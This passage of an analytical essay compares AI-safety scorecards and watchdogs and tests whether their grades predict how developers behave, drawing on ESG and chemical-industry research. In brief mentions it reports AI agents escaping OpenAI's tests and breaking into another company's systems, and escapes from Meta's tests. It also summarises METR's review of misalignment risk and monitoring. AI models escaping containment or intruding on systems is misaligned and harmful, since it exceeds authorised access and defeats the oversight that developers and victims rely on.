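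| **Realized harm** | Major safety incidents and the company's response | 1 | 1.9% |
| **Race dynamics** | None | 0 | 0% |
| **Counterfactual impact** | None | 0 | 0% |
| **Safety work and other conduct** | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of tests, outside testing before release, rewards for finding flaws, monitoring of internal models, safety research, support for outside research, military work, lobbying on safety laws | 10 | 29.9% |
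| **Performance of models and safeguards** | Four sets of safety benchmarks, protection of safeguards against retraining, marking of AI-made content, privacy | 7 | 13.0% |
| **Disclosure** | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests, standing instructions to models, intended model behavior, a report to the G7, the institute's survey, statements on extreme risks, the whistleblowing policy | 7 | 15.3% |

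Some indicators could go in more than one row. For example, the indicator on reporting serious incidents covers both a company's promises and its record. But under any reasonable sorting, adherence and realized harm would not carry much weight. The index mostly measures what companies write down and what precautions they take.

Realized harm has so low a weight because "current harms" is one of six domains and the incident record is one of nine indicators within it, or 1/54 of the total. Most of the other eight indicators cover models' benchmark scores and the robustness of their safeguards. The institute added the incident record only in this edition, and it concedes that the domain probably understates the extent of harm. The experts may well have given incidents more than one ninth of the domain's weight. For instance, they cited Grok's sexualized images in connection with xAI's F.

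The index has no indicator for a developer's effect on the race. The closest indicator is lobbying, since a company that supports a binding law is trying to slow its rivals along with itself. In their comments, the experts warned that promises conditional on competitors' behavior encourage everyone to lower their standards. But they had no evidence sheet on whether a company had shortened its testing after a rival's release, or whether others had copied its safeguards.

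The indicators also don't measure what would have happened without the company. Those for safety research and support for outside researchers come closest, because both activities can make other companies' models safer. Leaving out counterfactual impact is reasonable, given how little anyone knows about it. But a job seeker can't infer from Anthropic's first place that the world is better off because Anthropic exists.

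### Giving harm half the weight

A reader who cares more about harm can recalculate the ranking. In the last column below, the "current harms" domain counts for half of the total, and the other five domains split the rest equally.

| | Published score | Average of the letter grades | Harm at half the total | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.61 | Stays 1st |
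| **OpenAI** | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.06 | Stays 2nd |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.97 | Stays 3rd |
| **Meta** | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0.91 | 4th to 6th |
| **Z.ai** | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.02 | Stays 5th |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | 0.87 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 6th to 4th |
| **xAI** | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 7th to 8th |
| **DeepSeek** | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 8th to 7th |
| **Mistral** | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.07 | Stays 9th |

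The letters are rounded, so small differences in the new column could be wrong, but we can use the published overall scores to check which changes hold despite the rounding. If *S* is a company's published score and *h* is its unrounded score for harms, its new total is 0.6*S* + 0.4*h*. Assuming the institute rounds down, Meta's D- means that *h* is between 0.7 and 1.0, so its new total is at most 1.19. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each total at least 1.20, so Meta falls to sixth. The top three keep their order whatever the rounding. xAI probably falls below DeepSeek, but this isn't certain because an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7.

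Even this version doesn't rank companies by the harm they have done. Alibaba Cloud rises largely because its models did better on benchmarks than the experts expected. High scores may predict less harm, but they don't measure the harm a company has already done. The index also doesn't adjust the incident record for how many people use each company's products. Ranking the companies by incidents alone would require a separate grade for incidents, but the experts graded only whole domains.

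### Grading the text of a framework

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, grades only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, how it reduces them, and who is responsible.

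One criterion, for example, is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25% on one it partially addresses, and 100% on one it fully satisfies. Vague language loses points, so "we may consider" a measure scores lower than "we will" take it. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company or its critics can dispute any of them.

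Anthropic scored highest, with only 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. Some of the criteria may be unfair to such a young industry, which hasn't had decades of accidents to learn from, as aviation has. But impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

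The gap between the best company and most others is widest in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored 0%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. These measures don't require a scientific breakthrough, so companies have a weaker excuse for omitting them than for not yet being able to measure the risk of losing control of a model.

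SaferAI's method handles trivial promises fairly well, since a company that made only those would score close to zero. But a company can score well on promises that it breaks. As Stelling and colleagues point out, xAI committed to sharing its evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The draft of xAI's framework also contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks in July 2025, and the final version of the framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

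A company with careful staff and a short policy can also score worse than a reckless company with a well-drafted one. The researchers admit this, and say that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its 34% includes credit for a promise to pause that the company later dropped. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

### AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index

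Zach Stein-Perlman built AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that rated AI companies on actions that would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He weighted each action by how important he thought it was, whether or not the company had promised it. This partly solves the problem of companies choosing their own tests. No company scored above 5% on preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research.

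The weights were one person's judgment. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and said he saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing. That is a reasonable defense, but people remember and repeat a percentage more easily than its author's doubts. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it now offers little information about companies' current conduct.

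*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. IBM scored 95, the highest score in any edition so far, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Disclosure isn't one of the four standards, but outsiders need it to apply any of them. It also isn't the same as safety, because a company would gain points for openly describing a dangerous practice.

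The large developers scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. If they are right, a scorecard can improve the worst performers without making any company excellent.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into reporting. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves. This is partly a flaw, because it rewards paperwork, but the effort can also make companies more open. When the researchers first asked for such reports, in 2024, companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators, a direct effect that few watchdogs can match.

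### Watchdogs that start from a promise

The Midas Project, the watchdog behind the two complaints about OpenAI and California's SB 53, compares companies' written commitments with what they did, rather than grading the companies. It did this in its September complaint about unpublished risk assessments, which Forlini reported. It also collects records over longer periods. With the Tech Oversight Project, another nonprofit, it published The OpenAI Files, a site of more than 50 pages about the company's governance, leadership and culture. According to *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*, the site's sources include corporate disclosures and legal complaints.

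This method can establish a breach much more firmly than a scorecard can, because anyone can read the promise and check the release. But it is a poor way to compare companies, because The Midas Project investigates cases that look suspicious, and nobody publicizes the promises a company kept. If two companies each break 10% of their promises, a watchdog that examines 50 promises from the first and 10 from the second will find five breaches at the first and one at the second. The first will then look five times as bad, although both are equally reliable.

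The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company's restructuring published by late October 2026, starts from a promise OpenAI made in an agreement it signed with California's attorney general a year earlier. The agreement allowed OpenAI to restructure while leaving its nonprofit foundation in control, and it required the foundation to add a director who did not also sit on the for-profit company's board. OpenAI appointed the AI researcher Paul Christiano in September, about six weeks before the deadline. That made two such directors out of eleven, and the critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

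OpenAI kept its agreement, so it meets the adherence standard. Critics complain that an agreement meant to keep the nonprofit independent has left nine of its eleven directors serving both organizations. They have a point about independence, but the attorney general could have asked for more than one new director. An observer should distinguish a company's failure to do what it agreed to from a regulator's failure to ask for enough.

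The critics fault OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement and for dissolving several safety teams. Neither necessarily violates the agreement. The relevant clause requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee proper staff and resources, and outsiders can't easily see whether it has. Much of this part of the report card is therefore a judgment about the company's priorities, presented as a compliance check.

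Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that also monitors the agreements, connects them to the Hugging Face intrusion. It argues that OpenAI's staff decided how to test an unfamiliar model, whether to supervise it and how soon to resume testing, and that the agreements were meant to control these kinds of decisions. The coalition treats the harm as a reason to investigate whether OpenAI kept a particular promise, which is a better use of an accident than adding it to a list. The harm alone can't prove that OpenAI broke the promise.

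These agreements give watchdogs a better standard than a company's own framework, because the company can't rewrite them alone. But they exist only where a government had leverage. California and Delaware could impose conditions because OpenAI wanted to restructure, and most developers have never needed such permission.

### Judging with inside access

None of these graders can see whether a company's tests and safeguards work. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has sometimes had inside access. Its reviews also assess how dangerous a company's models are, while scorecards count the company's good practices.

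Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment part for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

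Judging by realized harm would show only that Anthropic's models had caused no catastrophe, while judging by adherence would show that the company had published the report its policy requires. The reviewers' explanation is more useful than either finding because it implies that the low risk may not last. A company that is safe only because its models are weak becomes less safe as it improves them.

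Reviewers with access can also accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it, or the reverse. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluators judged that a February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. That doesn't mean the risk was high. A scorecard that gives a company credit for publishing a risk report can't easily record that the report's reasoning is weak.

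Inside access still leaves evaluators dependent on the company. For its summary of a pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as "relatively lightweight". More access doesn't always settle the question. METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

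The terms have since improved. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 春夏冬 (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. In Gyges's view, METR would probably have to recuse itself under accountants' independence standards.

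Gyges is right that an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill isn't a regulator, but the claim that METR can't be a meaningful check at all is too strong. Its reviewers publicly called Anthropic's risk report inadequate even though Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which a captured evaluator would not be expected to do. They may still have been gentler than reviewers with no ties to the company, and readers can't tell. Having a group of such reviewers test the same model would be a good way to find out.

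### Who the raters are

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, and at least two of its indicators measure cooperation with the institute. One credits companies for answering its survey. The other credits them for endorsing an October 2025 statement the institute organized, which opposes building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. If indicators within a domain count equally, these two make up 3.3% of the total, more than the 1.9% for a company's entire incident record. Answering the survey helps outsiders, but endorsing a rater's campaign shouldn't count for about as much as a record of serious accidents.

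The institute says it chose its experts partly for having no conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel publicly disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework. This doesn't make her grades wrong, and people with no opinions about AI companies would probably know very little about those companies. But readers can't check whether she or anyone else graded OpenAI unusually harshly, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

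If all the expert raters think the industry is reckless, every grade will be low, but the ranking may still be right. Bias does more damage when it affects companies differently. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. This objection is reasonable for the indicator on protecting safeguards against retraining, which is very hard to do once a model is public. But that is one of 37 indicators, and a company that releases open-weight models can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised to do in Seoul.

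Money creates the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it doesn't always lead to a favorable rating. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, eight years before he founded xAI, and its experts still gave xAI a failing grade. SaferAI had a closer tie to the work it was judging. It helped write G42's framework, which then came third in SaferAI's own rating, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. One of the researchers behind the Transparency Index took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Both groups disclosed these facts, and readers can use SaferAI's published reasoning to check whether G42 deserved its place. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, whereas the index's reviewers noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay some of their outside testers.

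Nearly all the raters also rely on what companies say about themselves. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Yet it also found that the reassuring public statements of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from their companies' conduct. If companies' statements are an unreliable guide to their behavior, a scorecard built mostly from those statements is unreliable too, though a false claim in a formal report carries more legal risk than an optimistic interview.

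### Why raters disagree

SaferAI scores Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's experts also rated Google DeepMind well above Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the frameworks, and that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments on modeling risks and on monitoring models after release. The other two raters also gave credit for safety research, where Google DeepMind is stronger. OpenAI is second on the AI Safety Index and in SaferAI's rating, but it was second to last among the six companies included in all three editions of the Transparency Index.

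Investors have had the same trouble with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records. The economists Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies that produce them in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Credit ratings, which forecast whether a borrower will repay, agree far more closely. The economists then traced the disagreement to three causes:

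| Cause | Share of the disagreement | A similar case among AI raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** raters assess the same thing in different ways | 56% | Two researchers read the same White House commitment and give a company different scores |
| **Scope:** raters assess different things | 38% | SaferAI leaves out safety research, and AI Lab Watch includes it |
| **Weight:** raters differ on how much each thing matters | 6% | One reader gives harm a sixth of the total, and another gives it half |

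The small share for weight fits what happened when harm's weight in the AI Safety Index rose from a sixth to half. DeepSeek rose one rank, three other companies moved by at most two, and the top three kept their places. A reader who distrusts a scorecard should therefore first check what it leaves out and how it measures the rest. Changing the weights can't account for race dynamics or counterfactual impact if nobody collected evidence on them.

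The overall scores from the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI have a correlation of about 0.87 across the five companies that both graded. This looks like much closer agreement than among ESG ratings, but five companies are far too few to establish that. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 0.99. The two ratings also aren't independent, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks and received SaferAI's evidence. The institute also takes some of its information on safety research from AI Lab Watch. Agreement among several scorecards that Anthropic comes first therefore partly reflects shared sources.

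Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found that an agency that thought well of a company overall tended to score it higher on individual categories, a problem that may affect AI scorecards too. Anthropic leads five of the six domains of the AI Safety Index. It may be the most careful company in most respects, or experts who admire its research may have read its policies more generously. The institute could test this by having some experts grade documents with the company's name removed, although a well-informed expert would recognize many of them. Publishing each set of grades without naming the expert would be easier, and would at least show how often the seven disagreed.

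## Which standard best predicts safe conduct

Raters can agree about a company and still all be wrong about what it will do next. Insurers, regulators and job seekers need a standard that predicts this accurately. To compare how well the four standards do so, they first need a definition of safe conduct that doesn't favor any one standard.

### What counts as safe conduct

A developer behaves safely if it holds back when going ahead would seriously endanger other people, discloses the dangers and accidents it knows about, and repairs the damage it does, even when it loses something by doing so. The definition includes possible losses because almost any company will be careful when it has nothing to lose.

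Defining safe conduct as following one's own policy, though simpler, would make adherence the best predictor by definition. A company whose whole policy was to release models whenever it liked would have a perfect record. Defining safe conduct as the absence of harm would favor realized harm in the same way. It would also count luck as safety, since a company that left its model weights unprotected for a year would have behaved safely as long as nobody tried to steal them.

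People will still disagree about whether some conduct is safe. Holden Karnofsky thinks a company that pauses alone may make the world more dangerous, so he wouldn't count dropping the promise to pause as unsafe, while many of his critics would. An observer can score the companies twice, once with the disputed cases and once without. Disclosure and repair are less controversial, since hardly anyone thinks a company should hide an accident from its victims.

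### What the December 2025 grades foretold

There is little evidence on AI developers. One test is to compare the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (December 2025) with what the companies did over the following year.

| | Grade | Costly care | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ (2.67) | Refused the Pentagon's terms; held back Claude Mythos | Dropped its promise to pause; took two months to detect and report a false police tip |
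| **OpenAI** | C+ (2.31) | Disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion without a legal duty to; paused training afterwards | Lost control of the agents behind the intrusion; published no risk tiers for three releases |
| **Google DeepMind** | C (2.08) | Little that outsiders can see | Published no new evaluations when it updated Deep Think |
| **xAI** | D (1.17) | Little that outsiders can see | Let Grok make sexualized images of real people |
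| **Z.ai** | D (1.12) | Little that outsiders can see | Still had no published safety framework in June |
| **Meta** | D (1.10) | Disclosed escapes from its own tests | Weakened its pledge to pause, though perhaps before the grades came out |
| **DeepSeek** | D (1.02) | Little that outsiders can see | Still had no published safety framework in June |
| **Alibaba Cloud** | D- (0.98) | Little that outsiders can see | Still had no published safety framework in June |

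The grades seem to have predicted conduct best in xAI's case. The experts gave it the only F for current harms, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, and within weeks Grok was undressing people in photographs. But a random guess among eight companies has a 1 in 8 chance of being right. It is also unclear which evidence produced the F. The current harms domain then consisted of benchmarks, safeguards and privacy, yet *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) attributes that edition's lower scores in the domain largely to incidents involving ChatGPT.

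As predictors of safe conduct, the grades look worst for OpenAI, which shared the top grade for risk assessment, a B, with Anthropic. Seven months later, its models escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. In OpenAI's defense, a developer that tests and monitors its models more than others do will also have more failures to report.

Anthropic had the highest grade and gave up the most to be careful of any developer in the table, but it also dropped its most important promise. Even its restraint with Mythos is hard to score. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June, and the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Whether the release looks careful or premature depends on whether an observer trusts Anthropic or the department.

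The grades predict later grades much better than they predict conduct. Across the eight companies, the scores from December 2025 and July 2026 correlate at 0.96. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other five. Among the bottom five the correlation is only 0.14, and xAI fell from first of those five to fourth. The experts also scored mostly the same things both times, since 35 of the 37 indicators carried over.

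Anthropic's score has hardly changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave it 2.64, and its next two scores were 2.67 and 2.66. In that time the company abandoned a central promise and risked a large part of its business to keep two others. The experts may have thought these actions cancelled out, but a score that changed so little in such a year is unlikely to be a sensitive predictor of the company's conduct in the next.

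With only eight companies, a ranking would be evidence that a standard predicts conduct only if the match were almost perfect. If an observer judged that exactly three of the eight had behaved well, a random ranking would have a 1 in 56 chance, or about 2%, of putting those three on top, so a perfect match would be decent evidence. If only two of them were in the top three, the chance of doing at least that well by luck would be 16 in 56, or 29%. A single debatable judgment, such as whether OpenAI behaved well overall in 2026, is therefore enough to make the evidence too weak to be useful.

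### Whether an early lapse foretold a larger one

Another way to forecast a company's conduct is to look for small broken promises before large ones. In 2023 Anthropic said it would define AI Safety Level 4 by the time it reached level 3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards in May 2025, critics accused it of breaking this promise. Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's alignment work, called the accusation false. He pointed out that the current policy had level 4 thresholds for dangerous weapons and for automated AI research, and that the company had tested the model and found it fell short of both.

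Both sides were partly right. The original promise covered thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was approaching one. The 2025 policy included the thresholds, but not warning tests in the promised detail. Anthropic had rewritten this part in October 2024 and regarded the 2023 version as outdated. Its main list of changes didn't mention dropping the promise, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. Because Anthropic was applying the level 3 safeguards only as a precaution, the deadline may not have arrived.

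Anthropic probably committed no breach by the standard of adherence. It had weakened a promise about the next level of danger before it had to keep that promise, and few people noticed. Nine months later it did the same with its promise to pause, this time openly.

Mowshowitz recalls a similar, earlier episode in which many people had the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and some made major life decisions because of it. Ruben Bloom, one of the critics he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not do so, as a reason to worry less. Anthropic went on to build some of the most capable models, and its defenders said it had never promised not to. Someone who had kept track of these episodes would not have been surprised by what happened in February 2026.

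Such a list is less useful for choosing between companies. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta also weakened their pledges to pause, and if all four companies did so, no earlier difference between them could have predicted which ones would.

The list would also have failed to predict that Anthropic would refuse to give in to the defense secretary's threats. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, disillusioned by the revision, preferred to assume from then on that the company would give in, and then be pleasantly surprised. That was a sensible way to avoid disappointment, but it would have been a wrong forecast. Anthropic's record of loosening limits on its own research seems to have been little help in predicting whether it would loosen limits on a customer.

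### Betting on a pause

After Hubinger predicted a substantial chance that the policy would at some point force Anthropic to pause, Oliver Habryka set up a play-money prediction market. People could bet on whether the security measures Anthropic had promised as of late October 2023 would make it stop scaling up its models for a month or more. Habryka and Hubinger would settle the answer together, and if they disagreed, they would ask other researchers, starting with Buck Shlegeris. If Anthropic replaced its commitments with ones that weren't stricter, Habryka would normally count that as a no.

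The market's probability of a pause fell from 21% in February 2025 to 11% by October and about 0% by April 2026. The Brier score is a common penalty for forecasts. If the answer is no, it equals the square of the probability that the forecaster gave to yes. The 50% and 5% forecasts are included for comparison.

| Forecast of a pause | Brier penalty | Probability given to no pause |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.25 | 50% |
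| **21% (market, February 2025)** | 0.044 | 79% |
| **11% (market, October 2025)** | 0.012 | 89% |
| **5%** | 0.0025 | 95% |

The market did well and skeptics did slightly better, but this is weak evidence that the skeptics understood Anthropic better. A skeptic whose estimate was 5% gave the actual outcome a 95% chance, while the market gave it 79% in early 2025, so the outcome favors the skeptic by a factor of only 1.2. Mowshowitz is right that people who doubted the commitments should gain "Bayes points", meaning credibility as forecasters, but they should gain very few from this question.

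An answer of no also wouldn't show by itself whether Anthropic had kept its word. The security commitments were a list of measures to put in place before the company had a level 3 model. If it finished them on time, it never had to pause, and the answer was no. Habryka had argued from the start that the company could simply work through the list. A trader could therefore bet on no because they doubted Anthropic would keep its word or because they expected its engineers to finish in time.

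Many people have since said that they predicted the February revision, but fewer can prove it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post asked for links to forecasts made beforehand, and noted that Mowshowitz had bet on no. The commenter then looked through *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the prominent AI pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The most relevant passage they found was about executives who convince themselves that they must be first, which the commenter thought could be true even if Anthropic's policy wasn't empty.

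Yudkowsky's rule is that AI companies promise to do expensive safe things later, then break the promise when the time comes. The only exception he recalls is Demis Hassabis turning down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google, with an ethics board. The rule held for the promise to pause. But it is too strong in general, since Anthropic promised level 3 safeguards in 2023 and did build them, though at reasonable cost.

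Bloom says he predicted years ago that competitive pressure would erode any and perhaps all commitments. He based this on race dynamics, not on Anthropic's record of following its policy, which until then contained no clear breach of the promise to pause. In this case, the pressure on the company was a better predictor than its record. The method's weakness is that it gives much the same forecast for every developer.

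### Ratings and pollution

Researchers have much better data on older industries than on AI. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) tested the environmental ratings of KLD, an agency whose scores guided billions of dollars of investment. The study covered 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD gave each company yes-or-no marks on seven strengths, such as a good pollution prevention program, and seven concerns, such as recent fines.

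The researchers considered several kinds of investor, including deontological investors, who refuse on principle to profit from wrongdoing, and consequentialist investors, who want to reward good behavior so that companies do more of it. They argued that both need to know how a company has behaved and how it is likely to behave. People who disagree about why to judge a company may therefore want the same forecast.

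The researchers compared the ratings with penalties and major spills two years later, and with emissions figures that became public two years later, allowing for each company's size and industry. Companies with more concerns did worse:

| Effect of one more concern | Ignoring the company's past record | Allowing for its past record |
|---|---|---|
| **Toxic emissions** | Nearly triple | 33% higher |
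| **Value of penalties** | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| **Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%)** | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The total number of strengths predicted none of this. Even companies that KLD praised for preventing pollution didn't go on to pollute significantly less. Companies that KLD credited with beneficial products had more emissions, penalties and spills than similar companies without that strength, although Chatterji and colleagues warn against reading too much into single results among so many.

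Past performance was by far the best guide. A company's earlier emissions, together with its size and industry, explained 83.1% of the variation in later emissions, and adding all 14 of KLD's marks raised this to 83.2%. With the marks but without the earlier emissions, the figure was 74.5%. The researchers note that this fits more than 100 studies, in fields from medicine to college admissions, in which simple rules based on objective facts almost always beat expert judgment.

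If AI is similar, an observer should learn more from a bad mark than from a good one. The December 2025 grades roughly fit this pattern, since xAI's F was more useful as a warning than OpenAI's B was as reassurance. The similarity would also be a reason to doubt scorecards that mostly give credit for well-written policies, because such credit resembles KLD's strengths.

A good grade might even do harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of some of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, which found that favorable ratings led companies to perform worse. A company that learns it is ahead of its rivals may decide it can relax.

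### Responsible Care

The closest precedent for AI safety frameworks is probably Responsible Care, a program that the American chemical industry created in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public didn't distinguish much between chemical companies. The industry's trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Each company chose its own targets and reported on its own progress, much as AI developers do. The association didn't require outside checks of these reports, and it expelled nobody for falling short in the program's first decade.

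King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tracked the toxicity-weighted emissions of 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, so membership was, if anything, a bad sign. Members then cut their emissions more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each plant or company with itself over time, so the study doesn't show that the program made members worse. But it also found no sign that the program made them better, even though the industry's total emissions fell by nearly half.

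Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, objected that this comparison over time relied on the few plants whose membership changed and on unreliable production figures. They tried to correct for differences between companies that join and those that don't, using facts about each company's other plants that should affect its decision to join but not pollution at the plant being studied. They also found no reduction in pollution among members, and in some versions of their analysis, members' pollution relative to plant size rose by 7 to 9%.

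The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members had more of these accidents than non-members, with 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. But the researchers estimated that members would have had 4.31 without the program, which means it prevented 69% of their accidents.

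This effect is surprisingly large. It implies that members' plants were naturally almost four times as dangerous as everyone else's. The result is also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. When the same researchers matched members with similar non-members, they found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, somewhat under a third. The smaller figure is easier to believe and would still be a real achievement for a program without penalties.

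*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* suggests why the same companies kept their promise on accidents but not on pollution. Accidents are expensive for companies, and managers can prevent many of them by being more careful. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment, and the company gains little because most of the benefit goes to other people. An observer who knew only that a company had joined the program could not have predicted either result.

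AI developers' promises can also be sorted by whether keeping them serves the developer. Filters that stop a model from embarrassing its maker do, and so does security that keeps competitors from copying its models. Pausing mostly benefits people outside the company, so a promise to pause is likely to be among the first dropped. Anthropic's record fits this, since it built its level 3 safeguards and dropped its promise to pause.

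### Codes, enforcement and audits

Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined the results of 136 studies of unethical decisions at work in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). Once they took other features of the workplace into account, enforcing a code of conduct made a detectable difference to how people behaved, but merely having one did not. So asking a developer when it last delayed a release or disciplined a manager under its safety framework may be more useful than rereading the framework.

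Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examines when companies keep promises to regulate themselves, using American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to do so.

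The last finding best supports adherence as a predictor because it concerns promises as well as pollution. The other two have conflicting implications for AI. Anthropic wrote its first policy when no law required one, which is encouraging, but regulators have watched developers only lightly. Frameworks that companies write because California's SB 53 requires them may need more supervision than the early voluntary ones did.

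Outside audits may not improve safety. From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants belonging to members and non-members between 1996 and 2010, and found that certification had no statistically significant average effect on accidents. The effect may have been too small to detect, or the certifiers may have checked paperwork that had little to do with accidents. Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors may not make much difference.

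### Why rule-followers seem trustworthy

People may also rely on adherence to principles because of how they judge character. In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett told participants about people facing dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. Across five experiments, participants generally thought those who refused to kill were more trustworthy and preferred them as partners. They also trusted those who refused with more money in economic games.

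Evidence about who seems trustworthy may not show who is. Valerio Capraro and colleagues compared the two in a 2018 paper, *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are*. Other players expected people who refused to sacrifice someone in the dilemma to share more generously and return more of the money entrusted to them, but they did neither.

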